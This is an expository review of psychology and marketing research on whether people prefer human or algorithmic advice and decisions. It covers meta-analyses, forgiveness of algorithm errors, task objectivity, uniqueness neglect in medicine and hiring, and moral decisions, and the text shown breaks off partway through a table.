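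The 88% is probably too high as a general figure, because the instructions praised the algorithm as a sophisticated model by "thoughtful analysts" but did not praise the other participant. In the weight-guessing task, with only a bare description, 39 of 52 people (75%) chose the algorithm as their adviser.

Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 ordinary online participants. They asked both groups to do the weight task and to forecast Tesla's deliveries, sanctions for a cyberattack and the date of Britain's formal notice to leave the EU. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. The professionals' forecasts were about as accurate as the online group's when the advice came from people, and less accurate when it came from an algorithm.

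Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they resisted the advice. That was true on these questions, but three forecasts are weak evidence for a claim about expertise. The advice on one of them was also poor, and any expert who ignored it was right to do so. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions, which were imposed days before the deadline.

### Harder questions

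Participants who found the weight task difficult did not take more advice than the rest, but Logg and colleagues had not varied its difficulty. Bogert and colleagues varied difficulty using photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people, where each easy picture was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. In the first of their three experiments, labeling advice as coming from an algorithm increased the weight participants gave it by about 0.11 for easy pictures, and the increase was 0.036 larger for hard ones.

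That further increase is small compared with the general effect of difficulty. Hard pictures also raised the weight people gave the crowd's advice, by about 0.13. When people find a task hard, they mostly rely more on advice from any source, and slightly more on the algorithm's. However, the further increase was nearly the same size in all three experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the second experiment, where each participant received both kinds of advice, the label made a reliable difference only for hard pictures.

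The third experiment included bad advice that was double the true number. Participants gave it less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it was attributed to the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it was attributed to the algorithm. The algorithm label therefore increased the weight participants gave to good advice, but also slightly increased how much they discounted bad advice.

### Combining the experiments

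Meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, suggest that people prefer humans to algorithms, although these two papers alone would suggest the opposite. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21, where a negative number means a less favourable response to AI than to a human. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the human would be higher than a random rating of the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

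The spread around the average of −0.21 matters more than the average itself, which is of little use to anyone planning to introduce an algorithm. According to the full results, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −1.20 and 0.78. At the lower end, the human would win about 80% of such random comparisons, and at the upper end, the AI would win about 71%. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them favour AI.

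Qin and colleagues tried to explain why findings vary in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which combines 442 effects from 163 studies and 82,078 people. Their Capability–Personalization Framework predicts that people favour AI only when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't seem to need treatment tailored to the individual. When both conditions held, the average d was 0.27, meaning a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 58% of the time. Otherwise, the average was −0.50, a medium-sized preference for humans.

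*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* proposes that people's preference for AI depends on whether they think it is more capable than humans and whether they want personal treatment. The first condition is unsurprising, but the second helps explain cases where people reject AI they consider more capable. When AI seemed more capable but people wanted personal treatment, they preferred humans on average (d = −0.43 after the removal of eight outliers, as reported in the supplement). Qin and colleagues also tried several ways of sorting the same contexts by how analytical or emotional they were, but none predicted appreciation of AI.

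The framework explains average results better than it predicts the result of a single study. Even where both conditions held, the supplement's 80% range for a new study ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a mild preference for humans would not be very surprising.

Two larger meta-analyses from 2026 also report less favourable reactions to automated agents. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, combined 468 effects from 82,751 participants and found that customers respond less favourably on average when firms introduce AI agents such as chatbots. They attribute this to a prejudice against AI. Some of their studies examined firms that had not used AI before, so not every comparison is between a machine and a person. Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, also describes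 customers as reacting more negatively to automated agents, and uses 1,191 effects to examine how perceptions of warmth, competence and humanlikeness shape their reactions. These meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the totals suggest.

### Changes over time

The preference for humans seems to have weakened. Zehnle and colleagues grouped their effects by year of publication and by the kind of response:

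| Published | All responses | Judgments, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent period, people judged AI about as favourably as they judged humans, but they still felt worse about AI and were less inclined to use it.

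The studies in the table asked different people different questions over time. Only 14 of the 440 effects date from before 2010, compared with 300 from 2020 onwards, and researchers changed their topics and methods in the meantime. The newest studies appeared in 2023, so most participants probably answered before they had used a modern chatbot. These studies therefore can't show whether the remaining gap has since closed.

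### Type of AI and country

In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people responded far more negatively to robots (−0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24) or AI assistants (−0.22). Qin and colleagues, however, found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. The −0.83 is based on only 13 effects, and "robot" can mean a hotel receptionist or a machine on a factory floor, so neither result reliably shows how people feel about robots in general.

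Better evidence supports a difference based on how much the AI decides for itself. The average was −0.28 for systems with extensive autonomy and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for those with limited autonomy. The preference for humans was also stronger for decisions in law and public safety than for those in business operations.

The two teams also disagree about differences between countries, though they examined different questions. Zehnle and colleagues compared continents and found no reliable differences between samples from America, Europe and Asia, but they had no region for 42% of their effects. Qin and colleagues used national statistics and found more appreciation in countries with low unemployment, and more aversion in countries with high education levels and internet use. Fear of losing one's job could explain the first result, but countries differ in many other ways, so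 the correlation can't show that unemployment is the cause.

### Who the human is

Much of the conflict between Logg and colleagues and the meta-analyses can be explained by which humans the algorithms were compared with. About four-fifths of the effects in Zehnle and colleagues' collection compare AI with a human expert. The average effect was −0.27 for those comparisons and 0.01 for comparisons with non-experts. Logg and colleagues used strangers from earlier experiments, so their participants never chose between an algorithm and an expert such as a doctor or a financial adviser.

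*A meta‑analysis of the weight of advice in decision‑making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that information suggesting the advice was good was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave it. The label "doctor" gives people such information, and for many people the label "algorithm" does too, so a study that compares advice from the two is partly comparing their reputations.

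Knowing how well the AI performs narrows the gap but doesn't reliably reverse it. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when they were equal and −0.11 when the AI was better. If people cared only about performance, the average for equal performance should be close to zero. But 275 of the 440 effects come from studies that gave participants no performance information, so they had to guess.

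Being told how well an algorithm performs is also different from watching it perform. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that the well-known 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey examined how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, and that the participants in the 2015 experiments had either preferred the algorithm or been indifferent before they saw it err.

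### Choosing, adjusting and rating

Some studies show each participant both the AI and the human, and others show only one. The average in Zehnle and colleagues' data was −0.38 when participants saw both and −0.19 when they saw one, and Qin and colleagues also found less appreciation of AI when the same people judged both. Perhaps when a human is also available, people who would accept a machine on its own notice what they would be giving up. The pattern doesn't always hold, since three-quarters of Logg and colleagues' participants chose the algorithm when offered both. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided when they chose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings.

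People can also compromise when they adjust an estimate, but not when they must choose one side. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean employees a hypothetical pension to divide among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio from an AI system and could revise their own. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations.

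About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and nearly all of these moved towards the AI's suggestion, typically by half the distance. Counting only those who adopted the suggested portfolio would therefore show widespread rejection of the advice, while counting everyone who moved towards it would show widespread acceptance. The experiment doesn't show whether a human adviser would have moved participants further, because nobody received advice from a human. Following the AI didn't clearly help either, since the choice of portfolio changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their return for that risk.

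People's preferences may also depend on whether they use the advice or only rate it. In a meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, bystanders who only rated a recommendation showed no significant preference. People deciding whether to follow it preferred human advice, though less so when the decision had little to do with them personally. This may explain why Logg and colleagues' participants, who did act on the advice, favoured the algorithm when estimating a stranger's weight.

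Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) observe that studies of automated agents mostly measure responses such as trust, and only sometimes a behaviour such as choosing the agent. Of the 440 effects Zehnle and colleagues collected, the 67 with behaviour as the outcome averaged −0.14, against −0.23 for the rest. Their figures only weakly support their conclusion that aversion shrinks as studies come closer to real life. The difference for behaviour could be due to chance, and so could the difference between studies that paid people according to their choices (−0.16) and those that didn't (−0.22). Studies in real-world settings found slightly more aversion (−0.25) than other studies (−0.21). Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour.

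### Doubt and dislike

Someone who turns down an algorithm may doubt that it is any good, or may dislike using one however good it is. The remedies differ, because proof of accuracy can remove the doubt and leave the dislike untouched. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, uses an economic model to tell them apart. A person judges a piece of work by combining what she can see of its quality with what she expects from its source. The advantage she gives to the human is then

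advantage = w × (H − A) + D

where H and A are the average quality she expects from humans and from algorithms, D is her extra dislike of accepting an algorithm's work, and w is the weight of her expectations. This weight falls towards 0 as quality becomes easier to see.

Suppose a woman expects economists' answers to deserve 7 out of 10 and a chatbot's to deserve 5, and her dislike of chatbots takes another half point off the chatbot's rating. If two equally good answers are hard to check, and the weight she puts on her expectations (w) is 0.5, she rates the economist's answer higher by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5, or 1.5 points. If the answers are easier to check and w is 0.1, the gap falls to 0.7. If she can see their quality perfectly, only the half point from dislike remains. The part of her aversion that fades as answers become easier to check therefore comes from doubt about the chatbot's quality,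 and the rest comes from dislike.

Antoniou tested this with 349 people in the UK, who judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned 50p for each right judgment. Some participants saw questions with clear mathematical answers, and others saw questions that called for more opinion, where the quality of an answer should be harder to judge. Participants were told that the answers came from economists, that they came from AI chatbots, or nothing about the source, but the answers were identical whatever the label. Each participant's score was the number of answers they accepted minus the number they rejected, from −5 to 5.

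The economists' advantage was 0.26 on the opinion questions and −0.12 on the mathematical ones, and neither differs reliably from zero. Antoniou found no aversion to algorithms, so there was none to attribute to doubt or dislike.

Antoniou's study could have missed a typical level of algorithm aversion. By Antoniou's calculation, the test on the opinion questions had only a 52% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.34. For an effect of 0.21, the average in Zehnle and colleagues' data, the chance would have been less than one in four. The two sets of questions also may not have differed in the way the model requires. Quality should have been harder to judge in the opinion set, but participants judged about 1.2 more of the five answers correctly there, which suggests it was easier.

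On the mathematical questions, naming economists as the source raised the score by 1.04 compared with naming no source, and naming AI chatbots raised it by 1.16. Naming chatbots therefore added about as much credibility as naming economists, though only 38 people judged those questions with no source named.

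## Do people forgive algorithms less than humans for mistakes?

Most participants in those experiments judged an algorithm from a description, before seeing it make any mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested what happens after people see an algorithm's results. It opens with the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would forgive themselves for this mistake, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that made it. If people generally react this way, they will abandon good algorithms, because almost every forecaster is sometimes wrong.

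### Betting on a model

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read eight facts about real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each student had been compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's success from the same facts.

Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the right answers, and a third made its own forecasts and saw the model's as well. The control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They were paid $1 for each chosen forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

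The model's forecasts correlated .53 with the students' actual success, compared with .16 for the participants' forecasts, and betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it. The published test results imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between people who had seen both sets of forecasts and people who had not seen the model's.

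The drop was smaller in the other studies. It was a little over 20 points when 354 new participants chose between the model and a participant from the first study. Two further studies asked people to rank states by number of departing airline passengers, a task Logg and colleagues later borrowed. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing both sets of forecasts still reduced the share who bet on the model by about 13 to 15 points.

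Of the participants who saw both sets, 83% had seen the model do better. Among that 83%, the drop was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it. The exception was the smaller airline study, with 410 people. Dietvorst and colleagues had obtained weaker results in some earlier, similar studies, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found the effect again. The effect is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the task.

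Participants in the first study also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5:

| Forecasts seen in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

After participants saw the model err, their confidence in it fell to about the level of their confidence in themselves. Across the studies, however, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, so the model usually had to seem better to be chosen.

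People also overestimated the model's errors. In the larger airline study, participants who saw both sets of forecasts guessed that the model had missed by 6.5 ranks on average, when it had missed by only 4.4. They correctly guessed that their own forecasts had missed by 8.3.

### The perfect automation schema

One explanation is that people expect machines to make almost no errors, so a single error counts heavily against them. This expectation is called the perfect automation schema, and Prahl (2018) reviews the research behind it in *Mortal Versus Machine*. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people at first relied more on automated advice than on human advice, but that a malfunction could make them stop using the automation almost completely. Madhavan and Wiegmann's explanation was that people expect a machine to be rigid but reliable, and a person to be adaptable but fallible.

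A calculation shows how this belief can produce both high initial trust and a steep fall. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 95% chance that a diagnostic program is sound, in which case it errs once in 100 scans, and a 5% chance that it is faulty and errs half the time. She expects it to be right about 97% of the time. Then it misreads a scan, which a sound program would rarely do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program is sound is now

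(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.28

and she expects it to be right only 63% of the time. She also thinks there is a 95% chance that her doctor is competent, but she assumes that even a competent doctor misreads one scan in five. If the doctor makes a mistake, her expectation falls only from about 79% to 77%. She has reasoned in the same way about both. If she is treating the program unfairly, it is because she was wrong to expect an error rate of 1%.

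Participants in the larger airline study did expect too much of the model. Those with no practice thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Their expectation was still far from perfection. They also overestimated themselves, expecting 17 exact answers when people got about 2.

After seeing the model's forecasts, people halved the number of exact answers they expected from it, to 15. They also halved the number they expected from themselves, to 8, after making their own forecasts. The model's number fell by more because it started higher, but on this measure people were proportionally no harsher on the model. When they bet, however, seeing the model's errors made them less likely to choose the model, while seeing their own errors did not make them significantly less likely to choose themselves.

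### The appeal of a near-perfect answer

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. Someone who feels this way will accept a few terrible forecasts for a better chance of a perfect one. This explanation doesn't require people to hold any special belief about machines.

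*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) describes how people react to errors with a penalty function, which maps the size of an error to how bad it feels. A forecaster's expected penalty is the average of the penalties for its possible errors, weighted by how likely each error is. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4, while a human is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. The algorithm's average error is 4 and the human's is 5. But if the penalty is the square root of the error, the algorithm's expected penalty is 2 and the human's is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, so the human looks better despite being less accurate on average.

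Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants in one experiment would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. All the options were models, so dislike of machines can't explain this preference.

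Other participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's in tasks of varying predictability. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as the task became less predictable, as any forecaster's would. People still became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own had a better chance of being perfect.

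Dietvorst's later research found the same preference when people made predictions themselves. If a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2 and 5 as the most common result, predicting 3.2 minimises the expected squared error but can never be exactly right. Across 16 studies, participants tended to predict the most common outcome and to avoid impossible ones.

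This preference makes sense when only an exact answer wins, as in a contest to guess a cake's weight. It is expensive when deciding how much milk to order for a shop, because large errors leave the shop with empty shelves or spoiled stock.

People may also reject an algorithm because it falls short of a target. Chicago Booth describes another study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal. They stuck with human forecasting even though they believed the algorithm would beat them. They compared the algorithm with the goal, when the useful comparison was with their own forecasts.

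### Separating the explanations

People can choose a worse human forecaster over an algorithm because they expect machines to be flawless (the "perfect automation schema") or because they want a chance at a near-perfect answer. If they expect flawless machines, telling them the algorithm's error rate in advance should soften their reaction to its first mistake. The warning should do little to change the minds of people who want a chance at a near-perfect answer, and might even put them off the algorithm sooner.

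A stronger test would compare a steady human with an algorithm that is often exactly right but sometimes wildly wrong. People should prefer the algorithm if they want a near-perfect answer, but abandon it after its first wild error if they expect machines to be flawless.

The 2015 data suggest that seeing a model err puts people off even when they think it has a better chance than they do of being perfect, so the wish for a near-perfect answer doesn't fully explain their reaction. In every group of the larger airline study, participants on average thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among those who believed this, 63% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

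Equally, the perfect automation schema can't explain why people pay extra for one model over another with the same average performance. The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the problem. Inflated expectations can explain a sudden loss of trust after an error, while the wish for a near-perfect answer can make people avoid algorithms in unpredictable fields before they see any errors.

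### The same mistake from a person and a machine

The comparison in the 2015 studies was not quite fair, because the human and the model made different errors and the human was often the participant. A cleaner test gives people bad advice and varies only whether it comes from a human or an algorithm. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared human and automated advice in a forecasting task. People showed no general preference for human advice, but after receiving bad advice, they reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. Bogert and colleagues' crowd-counting experiment found a small difference in the same direction.

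People who think less of an automated adviser don't always use its advice less. In one of Prahl's later studies, an automated adviser replaced some participants' human adviser partway through. When the task was planning humanitarian relief, participants rated an automated adviser as less expert if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another machine, but the replacement had no significant effect on how much they used its advice.

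Some experiments find no asymmetry. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer an algorithm's advice after it had erred. A more recent example is *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025), which studied South Koreans who had invested in funds. In the first experiment, 189 people read a recommendation that supposedly came either from certified experts with more than ten years' experience or from an AI adviser. They trusted the AI somewhat more (4.79 out of 7) than the experts (4.44).

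In the second experiment, 294 people received three rounds of advice from either a human or an AI adviser. In the second round, about two-thirds of them learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Their trust fell sharply compared with that of people who had received good advice, but it fell about as much for human advisers as for AI. Han and Ko estimated that the error accounted for 14% of the variation in how trust changed, and that the difference in how people reacted to human and AI errors accounted for less than 1%.

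Han and Ko still describe trust in AI as unusually sensitive to error. Their own comparison doesn't support this, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Their human advisers were also experienced professionals, from whom people expect a lot, and this may have affected the result. The humans in the 2015 studies were the participants themselves or other people in the laboratory, so their errors were less surprising.

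After receiving bad advice, about half of the people read an explanation of what had gone wrong, such as a decline in biotech shares. Han and Ko conclude that the explanation repaired trust, but their averages make this doubtful. Trust rose from 4.50 in the first round to 4.75 in the third with an explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 without one. The two groups had almost the same trust in both rounds, so the difference between them must lie mainly in the second round, before anyone had read the explanation.

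Trust recovered about as fully without an explanation as with one, perhaps because people kept receiving advice. It also rose from 4.60 to 4.88 among people who never saw an error, which suggests that familiarity contributed to the recovery. People with more financial knowledge reacted more strongly to the error, and their trust recovered more. Nobody lost real money, though, and people who do might be slower to forgive either a human or an algorithm.

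### Random and systematic errors

Whether losing trust is reasonable depends partly on the kind of error. A random error is as likely to be too high as too low and follows no pattern, while a systematic error goes in the same direction each time a similar case comes up. Many of the admissions model's misses were probably close to random, since eight facts can't determine how someone's career will go. Seeing those misses showed participants that MBA students are hard to predict, which was a good reason to lower an inflated estimate of the model's accuracy, but not to switch to a less accurate human forecaster.

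An algorithm can be inaccurate without favouring anyone. If a program overestimates sales by 10% in every shop, managers should consider it less accurate until someone corrects it, but they have no reason to think it favours one shop over another. People should be less confident that an algorithm is impartial when its errors are more frequent or more harmful for one group than for another.

A single error is weak evidence that an algorithm is biased. Suppose 100 sound applicants, half from the north of a city and half from the south, apply to a bank, and its program wrongly rejects 10 of them. If the program is even-handed, 5 of those 10 are southerners, and if it is skewed, 9 are. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the program is skewed should raise that to only 17% after hearing of one wrongly rejected southerner. If they instead hear of five different people picked at random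 from the 10, and all five are southerners, they should raise it to about 93%. The program's overall accuracy is the same either way, so a customer who looks only at accuracy would miss the skew.

One good reason to be harder on an algorithm than on a person is that an algorithm repeats its mistakes. A formula that mishandles career breaks will do so for every applicant who has had one, whereas a manager who misreads an application late at night may read the next one correctly. People's prejudices can also persist from case to case, and they are often harder to check, because nobody can ask a manager to rejudge a thousand applications with only the names changed.

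Experiments on error usually measure confidence, trust or use, so they reveal little about whether people see algorithms as impartial. The second of the 2015 studies offers one clue. All 206 participants saw the model make mistakes and then compared it with themselves on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (they are much better). They rated themselves better at learning from mistakes (3.91) but the model better at weighing information consistently (2.33). People can evidently lose confidence in a model's forecasts and still believe that it weighs information consistently.

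## Which tasks do people think algorithms can do well?

People who believe that a model weighs information consistently may still doubt that this helps much in choosing a song or a romantic partner. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments, with more than 56,000 participants, on how trust in algorithms depends on the task. In the paper, a task is objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests on opinion or intuition. "Objective" here describes the task, not the judge, so someone can think an algorithm perfectly impartial and still consider it the wrong tool for a subjective task.

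### Objective and subjective tasks

One experiment compared trust in algorithms and in human experts across 26 tasks. People saw piloting a plane, diagnosing a disease and giving directions as among the most objective tasks, and recommending gifts, films or music as among the most subjective. They trusted algorithms more with tasks that seemed more objective. They thought algorithms were better than experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

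*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports that participants had trusted the human more than the algorithm in 20 of 26 tasks (77%). Only 13 of the tasks were more subjective, so those 20 must include at least 7 of the 13 more objective ones. People trust an algorithm more when a task seems objective, but often still less than they trust an expert.

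People's clicks on ads followed the same pattern. Castelo and colleagues ran four Facebook ads, offering either dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's ad and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For finance, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no difference.

How objective a task seems depends partly on how someone describes it. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes another Facebook experiment, in which two ads offered dating advice from an algorithm. One added that studies showed "objective, quantifiable data" to be the best way to choose whom to date, and more people clicked on it. The added line also made the service sound scientifically supported, which may explain the extra clicks. However, Castelo and colleagues report that evidence of an algorithm's success convinces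 people less when the task seems subjective, so a claim of success alone might not have worked as well.

A further experiment changed what people believed about algorithms. Participants who had to predict a stock index read either that share prices depend on numerical indicators or that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance on an algorithm was 0.41 after the first description and 0.22 after the second. Other participants also read that algorithms could create art and music and understand emotions, and the market description made almost no difference to their reliance (0.40 and 0.36). People therefore seem to reject algorithms for subjective tasks because they think these tasks need intuition and that algorithms have none. If so, they should trust algorithms more as they see them do such tasks well.

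### Four decisions at work

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee tested whether the same divide affects judgments of fairness. In 2016, 228 Americans each read about one of four decisions that either a manager or an algorithm made about a worker. Assigning maintenance jobs in a factory and calling in coffee-shop staff at busy times needed what Lee calls mechanical skills. Choosing applicants for job interviews and evaluating call-centre workers from recordings needed human skills. In a pilot survey, 21 people thought algorithms would be slightly better at the mechanical tasks and managers better at the human ones.

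Participants rated how fair the decision was, and how far they trusted the decision-maker to decide well, from 1 to 7:

| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning maintenance | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

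On the mechanical tasks, the manager and the algorithm got similar ratings for different reasons. People who read about the factory manager tended to assume that he was qualified and that giving out work was his job. Those who read about the algorithm mentioned its efficiency and impartiality. "It has no bias," one wrote. For scheduling, both got low ratings, mainly because they gave the worker only a few hours' notice.

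Participants saw the algorithm as less fair than the manager on the human tasks. Lee had expected the opposite, because prejudice has more room to influence decisions on those tasks. About half of those who read about the hiring algorithm called it unfair, mostly because they thought it would lack intuition, search for keywords or miss qualities that are hard to measure. A few said it would show no favouritism. But even an impartial algorithm can seem unfair if people think its decisions are based on the wrong things.

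The similar ratings on the mechanical tasks are less certain than the gaps on the human ones. With fewer than 30 people in a typical group, the factory algorithm's true fairness rating could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 points below the manager's to 0.3 points above it. Lee also mentions an earlier laboratory study, done with Su Baykal, in which people divided up real tasks. Participants found the algorithm's division less fair than their own group's or other people's, although dividing tasks sounds fairly mechanical.

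Both of Lee's human tasks also involve judging a person. Some participants objected to an algorithm doing this at all, an objection that greater accuracy would not address. One imagined that the applicant "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine", and others called automated evaluation disrespectful.

### Uniqueness neglect

Some of Lee's participants thought the scheduling algorithm would ignore how far the worker had to travel or how much stress he was under. The general belief that algorithms ignore individual circumstances is called decontextualisation. Psychologists use the term "uniqueness neglect" for people's worry that an algorithm will overlook what is special about their own case.

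*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use medical care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. They were also less sensitive to differences in performance when the provider was automated.

Suppose a diagnostic program correctly diagnoses 92% of ordinary patients and 70% of unusual ones, while a doctor correctly diagnoses 85% of both. If one patient in ten is unusual, the program is right about 90% of the time overall. A patient who believes she is unusual has a good reason to choose the doctor. But if half of all patients believe they are unusual, at least four in five of them are wrong, and choosing the doctor lowers their chance of a correct diagnosis from 92% to 85%.

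Several of the experiments by Longoni and colleagues fit this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and it disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised or when people were choosing for somebody else. The last result is the strongest evidence, because people who simply thought the AI was bad at medicine should not have wanted it for other patients either.

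People resist medical AI, but a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh that resistance. In the same data, they clearly preferred the automated provider when they knew that it outperformed the human one. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied to critics that they had never claimed people always refuse medical AI. They see resistance as one consideration that people weigh along with others, such as cost and performance.

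In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge identified another source of this resistance. People see medical algorithms as black boxes but overestimate how well they understand a human doctor's decisions. A patient may feel that she can follow her doctor's reasoning even though she would struggle to explain either the doctor's diagnosis or an algorithm's.

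### Job applicants

Job applicants have even more reason than patients to want someone to notice what sets them apart, since it may get them the job. In four experiments in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a job that suited them and to rate the fairness of the résumé screening from 0 to 10.

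In the first experiment, screening by a hiring manager scored 7.95 on average, screening by an algorithm alone scored 3.79, and screening by a manager with an algorithm's help scored only 4.97. Longoni and colleagues had found that resistance to medical AI vanished when the AI only supported a doctor, so people's reactions seem to depend on how the person and the algorithm divide the work. A doctor with a diagnostic program still sees the patient, but a manager who works from an algorithm's shortlist may never see the applicants it left out.

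People usually judge a procedure as fairer when it favours them. In the second experiment, participants learned whether they had got an interview before they learned whether a manager or an algorithm had screened them. Those who got one rated the fairness of the process 7.30 if a manager had chosen them and 5.11 if an algorithm had. Rejected applicants also considered the algorithm less fair. There was only weak evidence that the outcome changed the size of the gap.

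In the third experiment, Lavanchy and colleagues asked participants whether the screener could identify the applicant's unique characteristics. A mediation analysis attributed 48% of the algorithm's lower fairness ratings to this belief, and a more cautious method attributed 31%. Mediation analysis can't show that the belief causes the lower ratings, so in the fourth experiment they tried to change the belief directly by telling some participants that the algorithm, or the manager, could understand the meaning and nuances of a résumé.

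This description narrowed the gap by about 1.1 points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the narrowing came from lower ratings for the manager, perhaps because people had assumed that a manager would do more than the description included. The wording was also an odd way to address uniqueness neglect, because telling people that the screener used information about existing employees' performance and skills could easily make an unusual applicant more worried about not matching those employees.

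Many applicants have good grounds for this worry. Lavanchy and colleagues point out that older screening software scans for keywords and could reject an aspiring statistician whose résumé says "numeric modeler". Newer systems need not have this fault.

### Pleasure, morality and high stakes

Consumers make a similar distinction between practical and pleasurable goods. Chiara Longoni and Luca Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, found that people preferred AI recommendations when practical qualities mattered most and human ones when enjoyment did. They attributed this to a belief that AI is better than people at judging usefulness but worse at judging pleasure. Even for practical goals, though, the preference for AI reversed when the recommendation had to match someone's unique tastes. The Capability–Personalization Framework describes the same wish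 for personal treatment.

People also doubt whether machines have the right kind of mind to make moral decisions. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked about driving, legal, medical and military cases. People objected to machines making the decisions even when they turned out well, and this objection was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting machines to giving advice showed some promise in reducing the objection, but the objection was hard to remove.

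It is hard to tell from such cases whether people object to the moral content or to the high stakes. Filiz and colleagues at least kept the odds of success the same across their six stories, at 70% for the algorithm and 60% for the experts. The 143 German students in the study first rated how serious the consequences of each task could be, then chose whether the algorithm or the experts should do it.

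| Task | Seriousness (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
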